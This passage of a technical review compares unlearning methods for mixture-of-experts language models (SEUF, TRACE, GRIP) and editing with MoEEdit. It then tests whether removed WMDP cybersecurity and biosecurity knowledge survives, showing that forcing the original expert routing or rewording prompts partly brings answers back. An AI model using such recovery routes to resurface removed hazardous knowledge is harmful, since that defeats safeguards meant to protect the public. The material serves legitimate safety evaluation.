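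To continue the example, suppose a batch has 1,000 retain tokens and 50 of them pass through the expert, a frequency of 0.05. Giving each of the 50 a weight of 6 raises the weighted frequency to $50 \times 6 / 1000 = 0.30$, which matches the forget set. Increasing a token's weight raises the weighted frequency of every selected expert it passes through, so in a real model the weights are a compromise among those experts.

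The second term can undo most of this. With one selected expert, the best weight for its tokens works out as

$$\omega = \frac{f^{\text{forget}} + \gamma N_r}{f^{\text{retain}} + \gamma N_r}$$

For the example batch with $\gamma = 0.1$, the weight is $100.3 / 100.05$, or about 1.003, whereas full matching requires a weight of 6. Xie and colleagues tested values of $\gamma$ from 0.1 to 10, and the results hardly changed. Nearly uniform weights would produce that stability, but they could not produce much benefit. The code may scale the penalty differently from the printed formula. If it averages the penalty over tokens, the weight in the example would be 2.7 at $\gamma = 0.1$ and 1.02 at $\gamma = 10$.

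### Results with several experts

Xie and colleagues tested TRACE on the cybersecurity and biosecurity questions in WMDP, with general Wikipedia text as the retain set. The forget accuracy below is the average over the two subjects. "Selection only" means gradient difference applied to the experts TRACE selects, without the token weights.

| Method | Forget accuracy, Qwen1.5-MoE | Utility, Qwen1.5-MoE | Forget accuracy, DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Utility, DeepSeek-V2-Lite |
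|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 53.9% | 59.5% | 49.0% | 56.7% |
| Gradient difference, all weights | 25.6% | 23.0% | 31.3% | 37.2% |
| SEUF | 26.1% | 49.2% | 28.3% | 45.5% |
| ESFT | 28.3% | 53.2% | 24.9% | 51.0% |
| Selection only | 26.6% | 57.3% | 24.9% | 53.4% |
| TRACE | 27.1% | 58.2% | 26.4% | 55.4% |

TRACE lost less than 1.5 points of utility on each model, while SEUF lost more than 10. Selection accounts for 34.4 of the 35.2 points that TRACE gained over ordinary gradient difference on Qwen1.5-MoE, and 16.1 of the 18.2 points on DeepSeek-V2-Lite. The token weights added 0.9 and 2.1 points, respectively. On DeepSeek-V2-Lite they also raised forget accuracy by 1.4 points, so part of the 2.1-point gain may come from forgetting less.

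The pattern was the same with NPO as the base method. Selection alone raised utility from about 25% to 57.7% on Qwen1.5-MoE and to 54.0% on DeepSeek-V2-Lite, and adding the token weights raised it to 58.4% and 55.8%.

The team then used MUSE to remove the text of the Harry Potter books from Qwen3-30B-A3B. They skipped the usual step of first training the model on the books, because the model could already reproduce some passages and answer questions about them. The retain set came from a fan-written encyclopaedia about the books. All the scores below measure word overlap with a reference text.

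| Method | Word-for-word continuation (lower is better) | Knowledge of removed text (lower is better) | Knowledge of retained text (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 15.9 | 45.8 | 62.5 |
| Gradient difference | 6.9 | 36.5 | 57.2 |
| NPO | 5.1 | 34.1 | 62.6 |
| SEUF | 0.3 | 11.4 | 55.5 |
| ESFT | 0.0 | 26.6 | 58.7 |
| Selection only | 0.0 | 7.4 | 55.2 |
| TRACE | 0.0 | 10.7 | 66.0 |

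After unlearning with TRACE, the model scored better on the retained text than the original model. Xie and colleagues explain that training on the retain set taught the model material it had not fully learned before. TRACE also used two passes through the data, while the other methods in the main comparison used one, which gave it more opportunity to learn. Its score therefore reflects both the knowledge it preserved and what it learned during the extra training.

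The token weights appear to matter much more here than on WMDP, adding almost 11 points. This is surprising because, given their stated purpose, they should help most when the forget and retain sets use different experts. An encyclopaedia about Harry Potter probably shares more experts with the books than general Wikipedia text shares with material on hacking and biology. A better explanation may be that extra weight on retain tokens also strengthens training on the retain set as a whole.

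MUSE also tests whether an outsider could tell that the removed text had been in the training data. The ideal score is zero, but Xie and colleagues report zero for the model before any unlearning, which makes the unlearned models' scores hard to interpret. Those scores range from −39.3 for selection only to 38.6 for gradient ascent, and ESFT's is closest to zero at 10.4.

### Why do the two studies disagree?

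Xie and colleagues argue that one expert has too little capacity when several hold the knowledge, so SEUF needs more steps or a higher learning rate, which reduces utility. Their own MUSE results give this argument little support. SEUF lowered the score for knowledge of the removed text to 11.4, close to TRACE's 10.7, while ESFT only reached 26.6 despite training many more experts. On WMDP, SEUF lowered Qwen1.5-MoE's accuracy on biology questions from 65.4% to 26.7%. Editing one expert can evidently lower the scores enough, so the disagreement is mainly about how much utility is lost.

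The two teams tested SEUF and ESFT under different conditions.

| Condition or result | Zhuang and colleagues | Xie and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP questions | Cybersecurity | Cybersecurity and biosecurity |
| Forget loss used with ESFT | Gradient ascent | Not named |
| Retain data used with ESFT | None | General Wikipedia text, where the loss uses a retain term |
| Learning rate for SEUF | 0.0001 | 0.0002 |
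| Score threshold for ESFT | 0.15 | 0.1 |
| Utility on Qwen1.5-MoE, SEUF and ESFT | 50.1% and 45.1% | 49.2% and 53.2% |
| Utility on DeepSeek-V2-Lite, SEUF and ESFT | 51.0% and 51.1% | 45.5% and 51.0% |

The two studies report nearly the same results for SEUF on Qwen1.5-MoE and ESFT on DeepSeek-V2-Lite. The disagreement comes from ESFT's utility on Qwen1.5-MoE, which was eight points higher in the later study, and SEUF's on DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which was more than five points lower.

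Adding a retain loss could explain why ESFT improved. Gradient ascent alone did nothing to preserve other knowledge in the roughly two experts per layer that ESFT trained. The lower threshold would also have selected fewer experts, leaving more of the model unchanged.

The learning rate is a likely reason for SEUF's worse result. Xie and colleagues describe their rate as SEUF's original setting, but it is twice the rate that Zhuang and colleagues report. Xie and colleagues also had more knowledge to remove, since DeepSeek-V2-Lite answered 58.6% of the biology questions correctly before unlearning. They did not test SEUF at a lower rate, so it is unclear how much of the worse result comes from unlearning only one expert and how much from the high learning rate.

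SEUF's results also depend on the base unlearning method. Its best result on DeepSeek-V2-Lite used RMU and lost 1.2 points of utility, about the same as TRACE's 1.3, although TRACE got slightly closer to chance on the cybersecurity questions (26.5% versus 28.6%). On Qwen1.5-MoE, SEUF with RMU lost 6.3 points and TRACE lost 1.4. Training several experts therefore preserved much more utility on one of the two models, but this comparison is across studies with different starting scores.

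These results suggest that several experts can be trained safely if the retain loss reaches them. With retain text on biology and cybersecurity, even gradient difference applied to the whole model roughly matched TRACE, so limiting the number of experts seems most useful when the retain text is general. How the routers are controlled also matters. Zhu and colleagues found that training one expert preserved more utility than training all of them when a penalty discouraged changes to the routers. With a strict constraint instead, training all the experts in Qwen1.5-MoE left utility at 61% to 63%, compared with 53% for SEUF.

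### Could one expert hold all of the knowledge?

An unlearning method can bring a test score down to chance without finding all the experts that hold the knowledge. Each token in Qwen1.5-MoE passes through four routed experts and four shared ones in every layer, and SEUF changes one routed expert in one layer. Gradient ascent could train that expert to produce output that disrupts later layers whenever the topic comes up. The model would then fail the test even if the other experts still held the knowledge. For this reason, Zhu and colleagues argue that erasure has to involve several experts. Their claim depends on tests of whether the knowledge can be recovered.

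When Zeng and colleagues applied SEUF to their role-playing models, editing one expert was not even enough to lower the score much. Each model's three small LoRA experts had learned largely the same things. Training Llama 3 8B on the characters had raised its word overlap with the reference answers from 14.9 to 22.0 for the two characters to be removed. SEUF lowered it only to 20.4, undoing less than a quarter of the increase. On Qwen2.5 7B, SEUF undid about a third.

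The team then trained a version in which each character had its own pattern of expert use, with a penalty for experts that learned similar changes. SEUF worked much better on this version. It reduced the score on Llama 3 8B from 23.6 to 11.4, while the score for the 13 other characters fell by about one point. Gradient difference and NPO still removed more, with scores of 1.1 and 3.4.

Unlike the large models, these models have a router that blends the outputs of all three experts for every token, so the two unedited experts always contribute. In a sparse model, most experts are idle for any given token, so an edited expert has fewer others to compensate for it. Still, the comparison shows that the number of experts to edit depends on how the model distributed the knowledge during training. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) uses this by moving hazardous knowledge into designated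 experts, which developers can then remove.

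## Can the router be kept from shifting during unlearning?

SEUF adds a penalty to discourage the router from dropping the target expert, but training can still drop it if that lowers the forget loss by more than it raises the penalty. Zhu and colleagues designed GRIP (Geometric Routing Invariance Preservation) to rule out such changes on retained text. GRIP removes the part of each router update that would change which experts process the retain set. It does not restrict the experts' weights, and it works with any of the base methods. The idea is that if the router cannot shift, training can lower the forget loss only by changing the experts.

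### Null spaces

An expert's score for a token stays the same if the change to the expert's router row has a dot product of zero with the token's vector. The null space of a set of token vectors contains every change that meets this condition for all of them.

Suppose the retain set contains one token, with the vector $(2, 3)$. Its dot product with $(3, -2)$ is $2 \times 3 + 3 \times (-2) = 0$, so adding any multiple of $(3, -2)$ to a router row leaves the token's score unchanged. These multiples form the null space, a line at right angles to $(2, 3)$.

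Projecting a change onto the null space removes the part that points along $(2, 3)$. In the earlier rerouting example, changing expert 1's row by $(-0.21, -0.42)$ lowered its score on the forget token $(1, 2)$ from 1 to −0.05, and expert 4 replaced it. The change also rerouted the retain token $(2, 3)$. The part along $(2, 3)$ is about $(-0.258, -0.388)$, and removing it leaves $(0.048, -0.032)$. Expert 1's score on the retain token then stays at 2 and its score on the forget token falls only to 0.98, so both tokens keep their original experts.

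The forget token keeps its route here because its vector points in nearly the same direction as the retain token's. If the two vectors were at right angles, the projection would not protect the forget token's route.

In two dimensions, a second retain token pointing in another direction would prevent any change to the expert's row. Qwen3-30B-A3B's vectors have 2,048 dimensions. Zhu and colleagues estimate that the retain inputs that use a given expert typically span about 50 of them, which leaves about 2,000 directions in which the expert's row can change.

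### The two constraints on each row

The simplest rule would forbid any change in any expert's score on retained text. But the selection depends only on which scores are highest, so GRIP uses a looser rule. Let $\delta_i$ be the change to expert $i$'s row, $u$ a vector from the retain set, $z_i(u)$ the expert's original score and $S(u)$ the experts the router originally selected:

$$\delta_i^\top u = 0 \quad \text{if } i \in S(u), \qquad\qquad \delta_i^\top u \leq \min_{k \in S(u)} z_k(u) - z_i(u) \quad \text{if } i \notin S(u)$$

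The selected experts' scores stay the same. The other experts' scores can fall by any amount but can rise only as far as the lowest selected score. The selection margin is the distance between an unselected expert's score and the lowest selected score.

In the example, the four experts score 2, −1, 3 and 1 on the retain token, so the router selects experts 3 and 1. Their scores must stay at 3 and 2. The selection stays the same as long as expert 4's score rises by no more than its margin of 1 and expert 2's score rises by no more than its margin of 3.

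### Projection during training

Enforcing these constraints on the whole retain set at every step would take too much compute, so the training-time version of GRIP uses only the retain texts in the current batch and works in two stages.

1. It projects the change to each expert's row onto the null space of the retain inputs that used the expert.
2. It samples retain inputs that did not use the expert and checks whether the change would push the expert's score past the margin. If so, it subtracts just enough of the input's vector to bring the score back.

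With $\tau$ for the margin and $\varepsilon$ for a small safety allowance, the subtraction in the second stage is

$$\delta_i \leftarrow \delta_i - \frac{\delta_i^\top u - (\tau - \varepsilon)}{\lVert u \rVert^2}\, u$$

For example, adding $(1, 1)$ to expert 4's row would raise its score on the retain token by 5, which exceeds the margin of 1 by 4. Without the safety allowance, the formula subtracts $\tfrac{4}{13}(2, 3)$ from this change. The remaining change, about $(0.38, 0.08)$, raises the score by 1.

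Training takes 1.71 times as long with this version. To save memory, GRIP stores only the directions that the retain inputs use. This takes about a fortieth of the space needed to store a full projection matrix for every expert, which would be about 52 GB for Qwen3-30B-A3B.

The constraints hold only approximately. Subtracting a vector in the second stage can slightly change an expert's score on inputs that did use that expert, and the published algorithm does not repeat the first stage afterwards. The code described in the paper's appendix also projects the gradients before the AdamW optimiser turns them into updates. AdamW rescales each number separately, which can move an update out of the null space. For example, a gradient of $(3, -2)$ has no effect on the score of the token $(2, 3)$, but AdamW's first step would change both numbers by equal amounts in opposite directions, and a change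 of $(1, -1)$ does affect the score. Zhu and colleagues claim no formal guarantee that routing stays the same and instead rely on measurements.

### One correction after training

The training-time version has the same problem as a frozen router. Training the experts changes the vectors that routers in later layers receive, which Zhu and colleagues call representation drift. A projection that GRIP computed for the old vectors then protects the wrong directions, and the error grows with depth. Fully recomputing the projections for 128 experts in each of 48 layers, over as many as 10,000 training steps, would be very slow.

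The post-training version avoids this by waiting until the vectors have stopped moving. It first runs the base unlearning method with no constraint on the router. It then passes retain text through the original and unlearned models and records the vectors that reach each router. Let $U$ hold the original vectors as columns, $\tilde{U}$ the new ones and $\Theta$ the original router's rows. GRIP looks for a router $\Theta'$ that gives the new vectors their old scores:

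$$\Theta' \tilde{U} \approx \Theta U, \qquad \Theta' = \Theta U \tilde{U}^\top \left( \tilde{U} \tilde{U}^\top + \lambda I \right)^{-1}$$

The second formula is the least-squares solution, and $\lambda = 10^{-6}$ keeps the calculation numerically stable. Suppose unlearning swapped the two coordinates of every vector, so that $(2, 3)$ became $(3, 2)$. Swapping the two numbers in every router row would then restore all the scores exactly. Real drift is less regular, so the solution usually restores the scores only approximately.

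The formula does not use the router weights produced by unlearning, so the correction discards all direct changes to the router and refits the original router to the new vectors. This version takes 1.21 times the normal training time because it solves one problem per layer instead of projecting at every step.

Zhu and colleagues give their memory estimate for 2,048 retain vectors per layer, which is also the number of weights in each router row. The correction could therefore fit those vectors almost perfectly and still work less well on other text. They do not say whether they measured routing stability on separate retain text. The utility scores are more convincing evidence that the correction works, because MMLU is a separate test.

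### Results on two models

The main experiments again compared utility at similar forget accuracy, on Qwen3-30B-A3B and the cybersecurity part of WMDP. Utility was about 70% before unlearning. Each table cell gives the unconstrained result already reported, then the result with projection during training, then the result with correction after training.

| Base method | Forget accuracy | Utility | Routing stability |
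|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 26% / 24% / 26% | 32% / 51% / 55% | 0.21 / 0.94 / 0.99 |
| Variant that preserves output probabilities | 28% / 27% / 26% | 35% / 58% / 59% | 0.42 / 0.94 / 1.00 |
| NPO | 33% / 29% / 25% | 48% / 62% / 59% | 0.45 / 0.97 / 0.99 |
| RMU | 26% / 24% / 28% | 35% / 65% / 66% | 0.43 / 0.96 / 0.99 |

Both versions of GRIP improved utility with every base method. The largest gain was with RMU, where utility rose from 35% to 66%. This is the 89% improvement given in the paper's abstract, which is relative to the initial 35%. With RMU, the correction left forget accuracy slightly higher than projection did. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to the router shifting during training, which forced the experts to adapt to a changing mix of tokens.

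GRIP's advantage was smaller on a version of MMLU in which the model answers without first seeing worked examples. The model kept 86% to 90% of its original score with GRIP and about 66% with unconstrained unlearning.

The team also made the model unlearn news articles using the MUSE benchmark and measured how well it still answered questions about retained articles. For three of the base methods, GRIP raised the scores for word overlap with the right answers from 12.6–21.3 to 39.2–42.7. For gradient difference, GRIP raised the score only from 4.3 to 11.4 with projection and 9.4 with correction, although routing stability was 0.96 and 1.00, respectively. Stable routing therefore does not protect a model if the base method damages the experts too much.

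On the smaller Qwen1.5-MoE, they tested only RMU on cybersecurity questions.

| Method | Forget accuracy | Utility | Routing stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28% | 38% | 0.35 |
| RMU with SEUF | 25% | 53% | 0.87 |
| RMU with GRIP, projection | 25% | 61% | 0.94 |
| RMU with GRIP, correction | 27% | 63% | 0.99 |

The utility figures for GRIP are surprisingly high. Zhuang and colleagues measured 59.8% for this model before any unlearning, and Xie and colleagues measured 59.5%. Unlearning is unlikely to have improved the model's general knowledge, so the test settings probably differed. Zhu and colleagues do not report their own starting score for the model, so it is hard to tell how much utility GRIP preserved.

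### What happens with stricter or different constraints?

Zhu and colleagues used RMU on Qwen3-30B-A3B to compare several ways to restrict the router. The strict constraint in the table allows no score change for any expert on any retain input.

| Restriction | Forget accuracy | Utility | Routing stability | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 35% | 0.43 | 1.00× |
| Frozen router weights | 26% | 32% | 0.57 | 1.00× |
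| Strict constraint on retain inputs | 38% | 68% | 0.96 | 1.67× |
| GRIP, projection | 24% | 65% | 0.96 | 1.71× |
| GRIP, correction | 28% | 66% | 0.99 | 1.21× |
| Constraint on forget inputs only | 26% | 41% | 0.51 | 1.31× |
| Constraint on forget and retain inputs | 31% | 64% | 0.96 | 2.10× |

The strict constraint kept routing as stable as GRIP's projection did, but forget accuracy fell only to 38%. Constraining the forget inputs alone did little to preserve utility, because the router could still send ordinary text to different experts. Constraining both sets preserved utility but left forget accuracy at 31%.

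GRIP also needs a threshold to decide which directions are free, because real retain vectors vary at least slightly in most directions. A threshold 100 times lower than usual left fewer free directions, and forget accuracy was 31% and utility 59%, even though routing stability was 0.97. A threshold 10 times higher than usual lowered stability to 0.89 and utility to 59%. The team also varied the threshold separately in early, middle and late layers and found no reason to use different values.

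These results make it less certain that GRIP moves all the forgetting into the experts. The strict constraint, the lower threshold and the constraint on both sets restrict only the router, and each made forgetting harder. If the forgetting happened entirely in the experts, tighter limits on the router should have mattered much less. Some of GRIP's forgetting may therefore depend on router changes that its constraints still allow.

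Among the runs that kept utility at 59% or more, those with tighter limits on the router forgot less. Freezing the router is the tightest limit, and it seems to be an exception, because forget accuracy was still 26%. But utility was only 32%, so the model may have failed the cybersecurity questions because of general damage.

### Why does projection work better than freezing?

Representation drift explains why a frozen router still selects different experts, but it should also affect routing when projection is applied during training. In the earlier formula for the new scores, projection makes the term $\Delta\Theta\, u$ zero for the selected experts, and freezing removes both terms that contain $\Delta\Theta$. Neither removes $\Theta\, \Delta u$, the change in scores that drift causes through the existing router weights, yet routing stability was 0.96 with projection and 0.57 with freezing.

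One possible reason is that the vectors for ordinary text drift less under projection. If changes to the router can still produce some of the forgetting, the experts may need to change less, and these vectors would move less as a result. In that case, GRIP would succeed partly because it still lets routing change on forget text. Another possibility is that the code pushes selections back towards the original ones, which the published formulas do not do. Measuring how far these vectors drift under each method would help decide between the two explanations.

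The post-training correction does not raise the same puzzle, because it adjusts the router to the new vectors directly.

### Do forget queries keep their route?

The routing stability figures don't show whether forget queries are rerouted, because they cover only the retain set. Zhu and colleagues argue that the constraint also limits rerouting of forget queries, because a router uses the same rows for all text. The two-dimensional example partly supports this, since the update after projection lowered expert 1's score on the forget token by only 0.016. But GRIP's training ran for up to 10,000 steps, and about 62 such updates in a row would make the router choose expert 4 for the forget token without changing expert 1's score on the retain token.

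GRIP's protection may be weakest for the experts used most heavily on the forget set. Xie and colleagues found that these experts often receive little ordinary text, and GRIP fixes an expert's score only on the retain inputs that used it. If 1% of 2,048 retain inputs used a target expert, they would restrict at most about 20 of the 2,048 dimensions in that expert's router row. Training could then lower the expert's score on forget queries by changing the row in many other directions.

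Some forget queries evidently change route under GRIP. Zhu and colleagues report a GRIP result for the forced-routing test, which runs the unlearned model on its original expert selections and uses only queries whose selections changed during unlearning. They do not say how many queries changed route. Measuring routing stability on the forget set would show this directly and would need no new method.

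Keeping the routing of retained text completely unchanged may not be the right target, because a model that had never trained on the forget set would probably route ordinary text somewhat differently from the original model. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge this and expect the difference to matter more when the forget set is large or closely related to the retain set.

### Is the comparison with SEUF fair?

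Zhu and colleagues describe SEUF as using a soft $L_2$ penalty on the router weights (the sum of their squares). They conclude that this penalty allows routing to drift, while GRIP's hard constraint prevents it. However, SEUF's anchor loss acts on the router's outputs, the shares it gives to the experts in the target layer.

A penalty on changes to the router's parameters would start at zero and resist every change equally. The anchor loss is designed to change the original routing, because it pushes the router to give the target expert all the weight. It can therefore start well above zero, and in the earlier example it was 0.14 before any unlearning.

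It is not entirely clear which penalty the team used, because "router weights" can also mean the shares and they do not give the formula. But their two-by-two ablation includes a version that applies the soft penalty while training all the experts. That version makes more sense with a penalty on the parameters, because the anchor loss needs particular target experts.

Zhu and colleagues' SEUF result on Qwen1.5-MoE nearly matches the original one, which is reassuring. Their result on Qwen3-30B-A3B can't be checked the same way, because Zhuang and colleagues did not test that model. Zhu and colleagues also used a learning rate of 0.00003 for every method, less than a third of the rate in the original SEUF experiments. Until someone repeats the comparison with the original anchor loss, GRIP's lead over SEUF on the larger model is less certain than its lead over unconstrained unlearning.

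### Can routing stay stable when editing single facts?

Knowledge editing changes a particular fact in a trained model, for example so that it names Google instead of Microsoft as the owner of Bing Videos. The same four researchers who developed GRIP apply null spaces to this problem in *MoEEdit* (Gu, Wei and colleagues, 2026), but here they constrain the experts and leave the router's weights unchanged.

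Each expert ends with a matrix $W_i$ that turns an internal vector $k$ into the expert's output. MoEEdit adds a change to this matrix:

$$W_i' = W_i + \hat{\Delta}_i P_i, \qquad P_i k \approx 0 \ \text{ for preserved text}$$

The matrix $P_i$ projects onto the null space of the internal vectors that come from text the edit should not affect, so the expert's output on that text barely changes whatever value $\hat{\Delta}_i$ takes. The routers in later layers therefore receive almost the same vectors and select almost the same experts. GRIP instead restricts the router or corrects it afterwards.

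MoEEdit first finds a layer output that would lead the model to give the new answer. It then adjusts the experts so that their weighted sum comes close to that output. Solving for all 128 experts together would require inverting a very large matrix, so MoEEdit adjusts one expert at a time while holding the others fixed, and repeats this for several passes.

Gu and colleagues made 1,000 edits to Qwen3-30B-A3B in batches of 50, using CounterFact, a set of invented facts. An edit succeeds if the model assigns a higher probability to the new answer than to the old one. The routing figures cover layers 11 to 40.

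| Method | Edits that succeed | Success on paraphrases | Related facts still correct | Routing stability on preserved facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 13.3% | 15.1% | 84.5% | – |
| Fine-tuning | 80.7% | 64.0% | 41.4% | 0.25–0.31 |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on the size of the change | 82.4% | 22.8% | 71.5% | 0.49–0.53 |
| UnKE, an earlier editing method | 89.3% | 82.9% | 48.2% | 0.42–0.50 |
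| MoEEdit | 99.3% | 94.1% | 81.0% | 0.87–0.90 |

MoEEdit made more successful edits than the other methods and did less damage to related facts. Gu and colleagues also found that routing was about as stable on the edited facts as on the preserved ones. So, for single facts, a model can learn a new answer while still sending the question to nearly all the same experts as before. This does not show that the old answer is gone, because the test only compares how likely the two answers are.

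Results were more mixed on the 20-billion-parameter GPT-OSS. MoEEdit succeeded on 95.9% of the CounterFact edits but only 44.1% of the paraphrases, compared with 58.4% for fine-tuning. On ZsRE, a second set of facts, MoEEdit did better than the other methods on paraphrases in both models.

The null-space projection explains only part of MoEEdit's stable routing. Without it, stability in Qwen3-30B-A3B was about 0.73, still far above the other methods. The rest of the advantage must come from other differences, such as where and how strongly each method changes the model. Gu and colleagues do not report how well the edits worked without projection, so it is unclear how much stable routing improved the edits. The routing and accuracy figures for ordinary fine-tuning also appear to come from different runs, since the edited layer is listed as layer 7 for the routing test and layer 30 in the paper's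 general settings.

Constraining the experts in this way might also help with unlearning, but neither paper tests it. Removing a whole subject probably requires larger changes than replacing single facts, and texts about the subject share much of their vocabulary and grammar with ordinary text. If they also share many of the experts' internal directions, a constraint that protects ordinary text would limit how much the experts can be changed to remove the subject.

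## Is the knowledge erased, or does it survive in bypassed experts?

An unlearned model that scores 25% on WMDP does no better than guessing, but the score does not show what happened to the knowledge. Training may have erased it from the weights. It may instead remain intact in bypassed experts, which the router no longer selects for the topic. It may also be suppressed, meaning that the original experts still run and still hold it, but a change elsewhere in the model prevents a correct answer. Suppression can also happen in dense models, which have no router.

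The four-expert example from the first section illustrates the difference. The router selected experts 3 and 1, with renormalised weights of 0.731 and 0.269. Expert 3's output was (4, 0), so it contributed 0.731 × 4 = 2.92 to the first number. Suppose the model cannot answer correctly without this contribution, and no other expert supplies it.

- Erasure changes expert 3 so that it outputs (0, 0).
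- Bypassing leaves expert 3 unchanged but lowers its router score from 2 to −0.05, so that expert 4, which scores 0, replaces it.
- Suppression leaves expert 3 and the router unchanged, but a later layer subtracts 2.92 from the first number.

The model gets the question wrong in every case. Real training can also do all of these at once, to different degrees for different questions. Distinguishing them requires tests beyond asking the question again.

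| Test | If the knowledge is erased | If it is bypassed | If it is suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | Near chance | Near chance | Near chance |
| Original expert selections (forced routing) | Near chance | Accuracy rises | Little change |
| Changed prompts | Near chance | Accuracy may rise if the new wording reaches the original experts | Accuracy may rise |
| Retraining on part of the forget set, then testing on the rest | No better than a model that never learned the material | Accuracy rises quickly | Accuracy rises quickly |

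### How does the forced-routing test work?

Zhu and colleagues designed the forced-routing test to detect bypassed knowledge. For each question, they run the original model and record which experts its routers select. They then run the unlearned model on the same question, override its routers to use the recorded experts, and count the correct answers. The test requires the weights of both models, so it suits a developer auditing its own work. Zhu and colleagues present it as a diagnostic rather than a realistic attack.

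They ran it on cybersecurity questions from WMDP, using only questions whose expert selections had changed during unlearning.

| Method | Forget accuracy, own routing | Forget accuracy, original selections | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary unlearning | 26% | 37% | 11 points |
| SEUF | 25% | 33% | 8 points |
| GRIP, projection during training | 24% | 27% | 3 points |

The rise, which Zhu and colleagues call the "recovery rate", is a difference between two accuracies in percentage points, although they describe it as the fraction of forgotten queries that the test recovers. That fraction depends on the original model's accuracy, which they do not report. If the original model answered 50% of the questions correctly, ordinary unlearning removed 24 points and forced routing restored 11 of them, or 46%. If it answered 65% correctly, forced routing restored 28% of the loss.

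The accuracies also include lucky guesses. If a model knows a fraction $k$ of the answers and guesses the rest, its expected accuracy is

$$0.25 + 0.75\,k$$

An accuracy of 37% then means knowing about 16% of the answers, 33% means about 11%, and 27% means about 3%.

Small differences between the methods may be noise. An accuracy near 25% on 2,000 questions has a standard error of about one percentage point, and variation between training runs would add to it. Zhu and colleagues report no repeat runs of this test. For related single-run experiments, they warn against reading much into differences below about two points. They call GRIP's three-point rise "within noise margins". By that standard, the three-point gap between SEUF and ordinary unlearning also means little. The eight-point gap between ordinary unlearning and GRIP is more convincing.

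### What can the test miss?

A rise in accuracy may not come from the removed knowledge. Ordinary unlearning with RMU left Qwen3-30B-A3B with a utility of 35%, so the model had trouble with questions on any subject. Restoring the original expert selections may have repaired some of this damage, and a more capable model can answer some WMDP questions by reasoning or ruling out bad options. Running the same test on MMLU would show how much general ability forced routing restores.

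A small rise, on the other hand, does not prove erasure, because suppressed knowledge could produce the same result if the original experts were already running. This is especially likely with RMU, which distorts the model's internal vectors. An expert in a later layer could keep all its knowledge and still fail because its input is distorted.

The published procedure also fixes which experts run without specifying how much weight each one gets, which affects the result. In the bypassing example, forcing the model to use experts 3 and 1 while keeping the new router scores of −0.05 and 1 gives expert 3 a weight of only 0.259. Expert 3 then contributes 1.04 to the first number instead of the original 2.92, even though the expert has not changed. Also restoring the original routing weights might recover more.

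GRIP's result is also hard to interpret because GRIP may keep forget queries close to their original routes. If it does, forcing those routes changes little, and accuracy will barely rise whether or not the experts have lost the knowledge. The three-point rise is good evidence that little knowledge is bypassed, but the test can't establish Zhu and colleagues' conclusion that GRIP achieves "genuine parameter-level erasure".

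They ran the test only on the version of GRIP that projects router updates during training. The other version, which corrects the routers after ordinary unlearning, would probably do worse. It changes only the routers, so it cannot erase knowledge that ordinary unlearning left in the experts. Because the test overrides the routers' selections, the corrected and uncorrected models would run identical experts and differ only in the weights the routers give those experts. If the ordinary unlearning in the table used RMU, as seems likely from the matching scores, the corrected model's accuracy under forced routing should also be close to 37%, nine points above the 28% it scores with its own routing.

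### Is it enough to train more experts?

Unlike SEUF, GRIP puts a hard constraint on the routers and trains all the experts. To separate the effects of these two differences, Zhu and colleagues tested every combination, using RMU on Qwen3-30B-A3B. The last column is the ordinary forget accuracy plus the rise under forced routing.

| Router constraint | Experts trained | Forget accuracy | Utility | Routing stability | Rise under forced routing | Accuracy under forced routing |
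|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft penalty (SEUF) | One | 25% | 58% | 0.89 | 8 points | 33% |
| Soft penalty | All | 26% | 47% | 0.88 | 7 points | 33% |
| Hard projection | One | 27% | 60% | 0.96 | 7 points | 34% |
| Hard projection (GRIP) | All | 24% | 65% | 0.96 | 3 points | 27% |

Accuracy under forced routing stayed near chance only when the team both used the hard constraint and trained all the experts. Making only one of these changes reduced the rise in accuracy by one point, which could easily be noise.

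Zhu and colleagues explain that training every expert under a soft penalty increases the shift in expert selection, which cancels the benefit of reaching more experts. Routing stability fell only from 0.89 to 0.88, which gives this explanation little support, but it was measured only on the retain set.

The run with a hard constraint and one trained expert is the most informative about single-expert unlearning. Forcing the original routing in that run raised accuracy by seven points. Forced routing can raise accuracy only if it changes a question's route, so some forget queries must have changed route during unlearning, even though routing on retained text was very stable. The original route also still led to some correct answers after unlearning.

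This supports Zhu and colleagues' view that erasure has to involve several experts. After single-expert unlearning, the model could still reach roughly a tenth of the answers through the original route. But SEUF did no worse than ordinary unlearning, which trains far more of the model and had an 11-point rise.

The evidence is narrow. It comes from one model, one subject and one base method, and GRIP differs from the other three combinations by four or five points. Zhu and colleagues' soft penalty may also differ from SEUF's anchor loss. Testing TRACE would also be useful, because it trains several experts without constraining how their inputs shift. In their main experiments, Xie and colleagues measure only how well the unlearned model answers under its own routing.

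### Can changed prompts bring the answers back?

Zhu and colleagues also tested the unlearned models with two kinds of changed prompt, which require no access to the weights. The table gives the average result.

| Model | Forget accuracy, ordinary prompts | Forget accuracy, changed prompts | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary unlearning | 26% | 37.5% | 11.5 points |
| SEUF | 25% | 33.5% | 8.5 points |
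| GRIP, projection during training | 24% | 28.5% | 4.5 points |
| Dense model after unlearning | 25% | 27.5% | 2.5 points |

The two-point difference between GRIP and the dense model is too small to interpret from single runs. The dense model in the paper's main WMDP results is Zephyr 7B, which differs from Qwen3-30B-A3B in size and training as well as architecture, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of having a router.

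For the three mixture-of-experts models, changing the prompts raised accuracy by about as much as forced routing did, so someone without access to the routers could recover roughly as many answers as someone who controls them. The new wording may have caused the routers to select the original experts again. It may also have restored some general ability to answer questions, which would weaken the evidence that forced routing reveals hidden knowledge. Recording which experts were selected during the prompt test would help distinguish these explanations.

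Zhuang and colleagues reported no recovery in a different test of SEUF. They used gradient ascent to remove knowledge of famous people from DeepSeek-V2-Lite, then ran an automated prompt attack on 400 samples. The forget score was 0.01 before and after the attack. The attack lowered the target expert's affinity score, but the expert still ranked highest in its layer.

The two SEUF results are compatible because a model with only partial knowledge can pick the right answer from four options but may not be able to write it, as the test on famous people requires. Gradient ascent may also have left the model unable to write anything sensible about these people, whatever the prompt.

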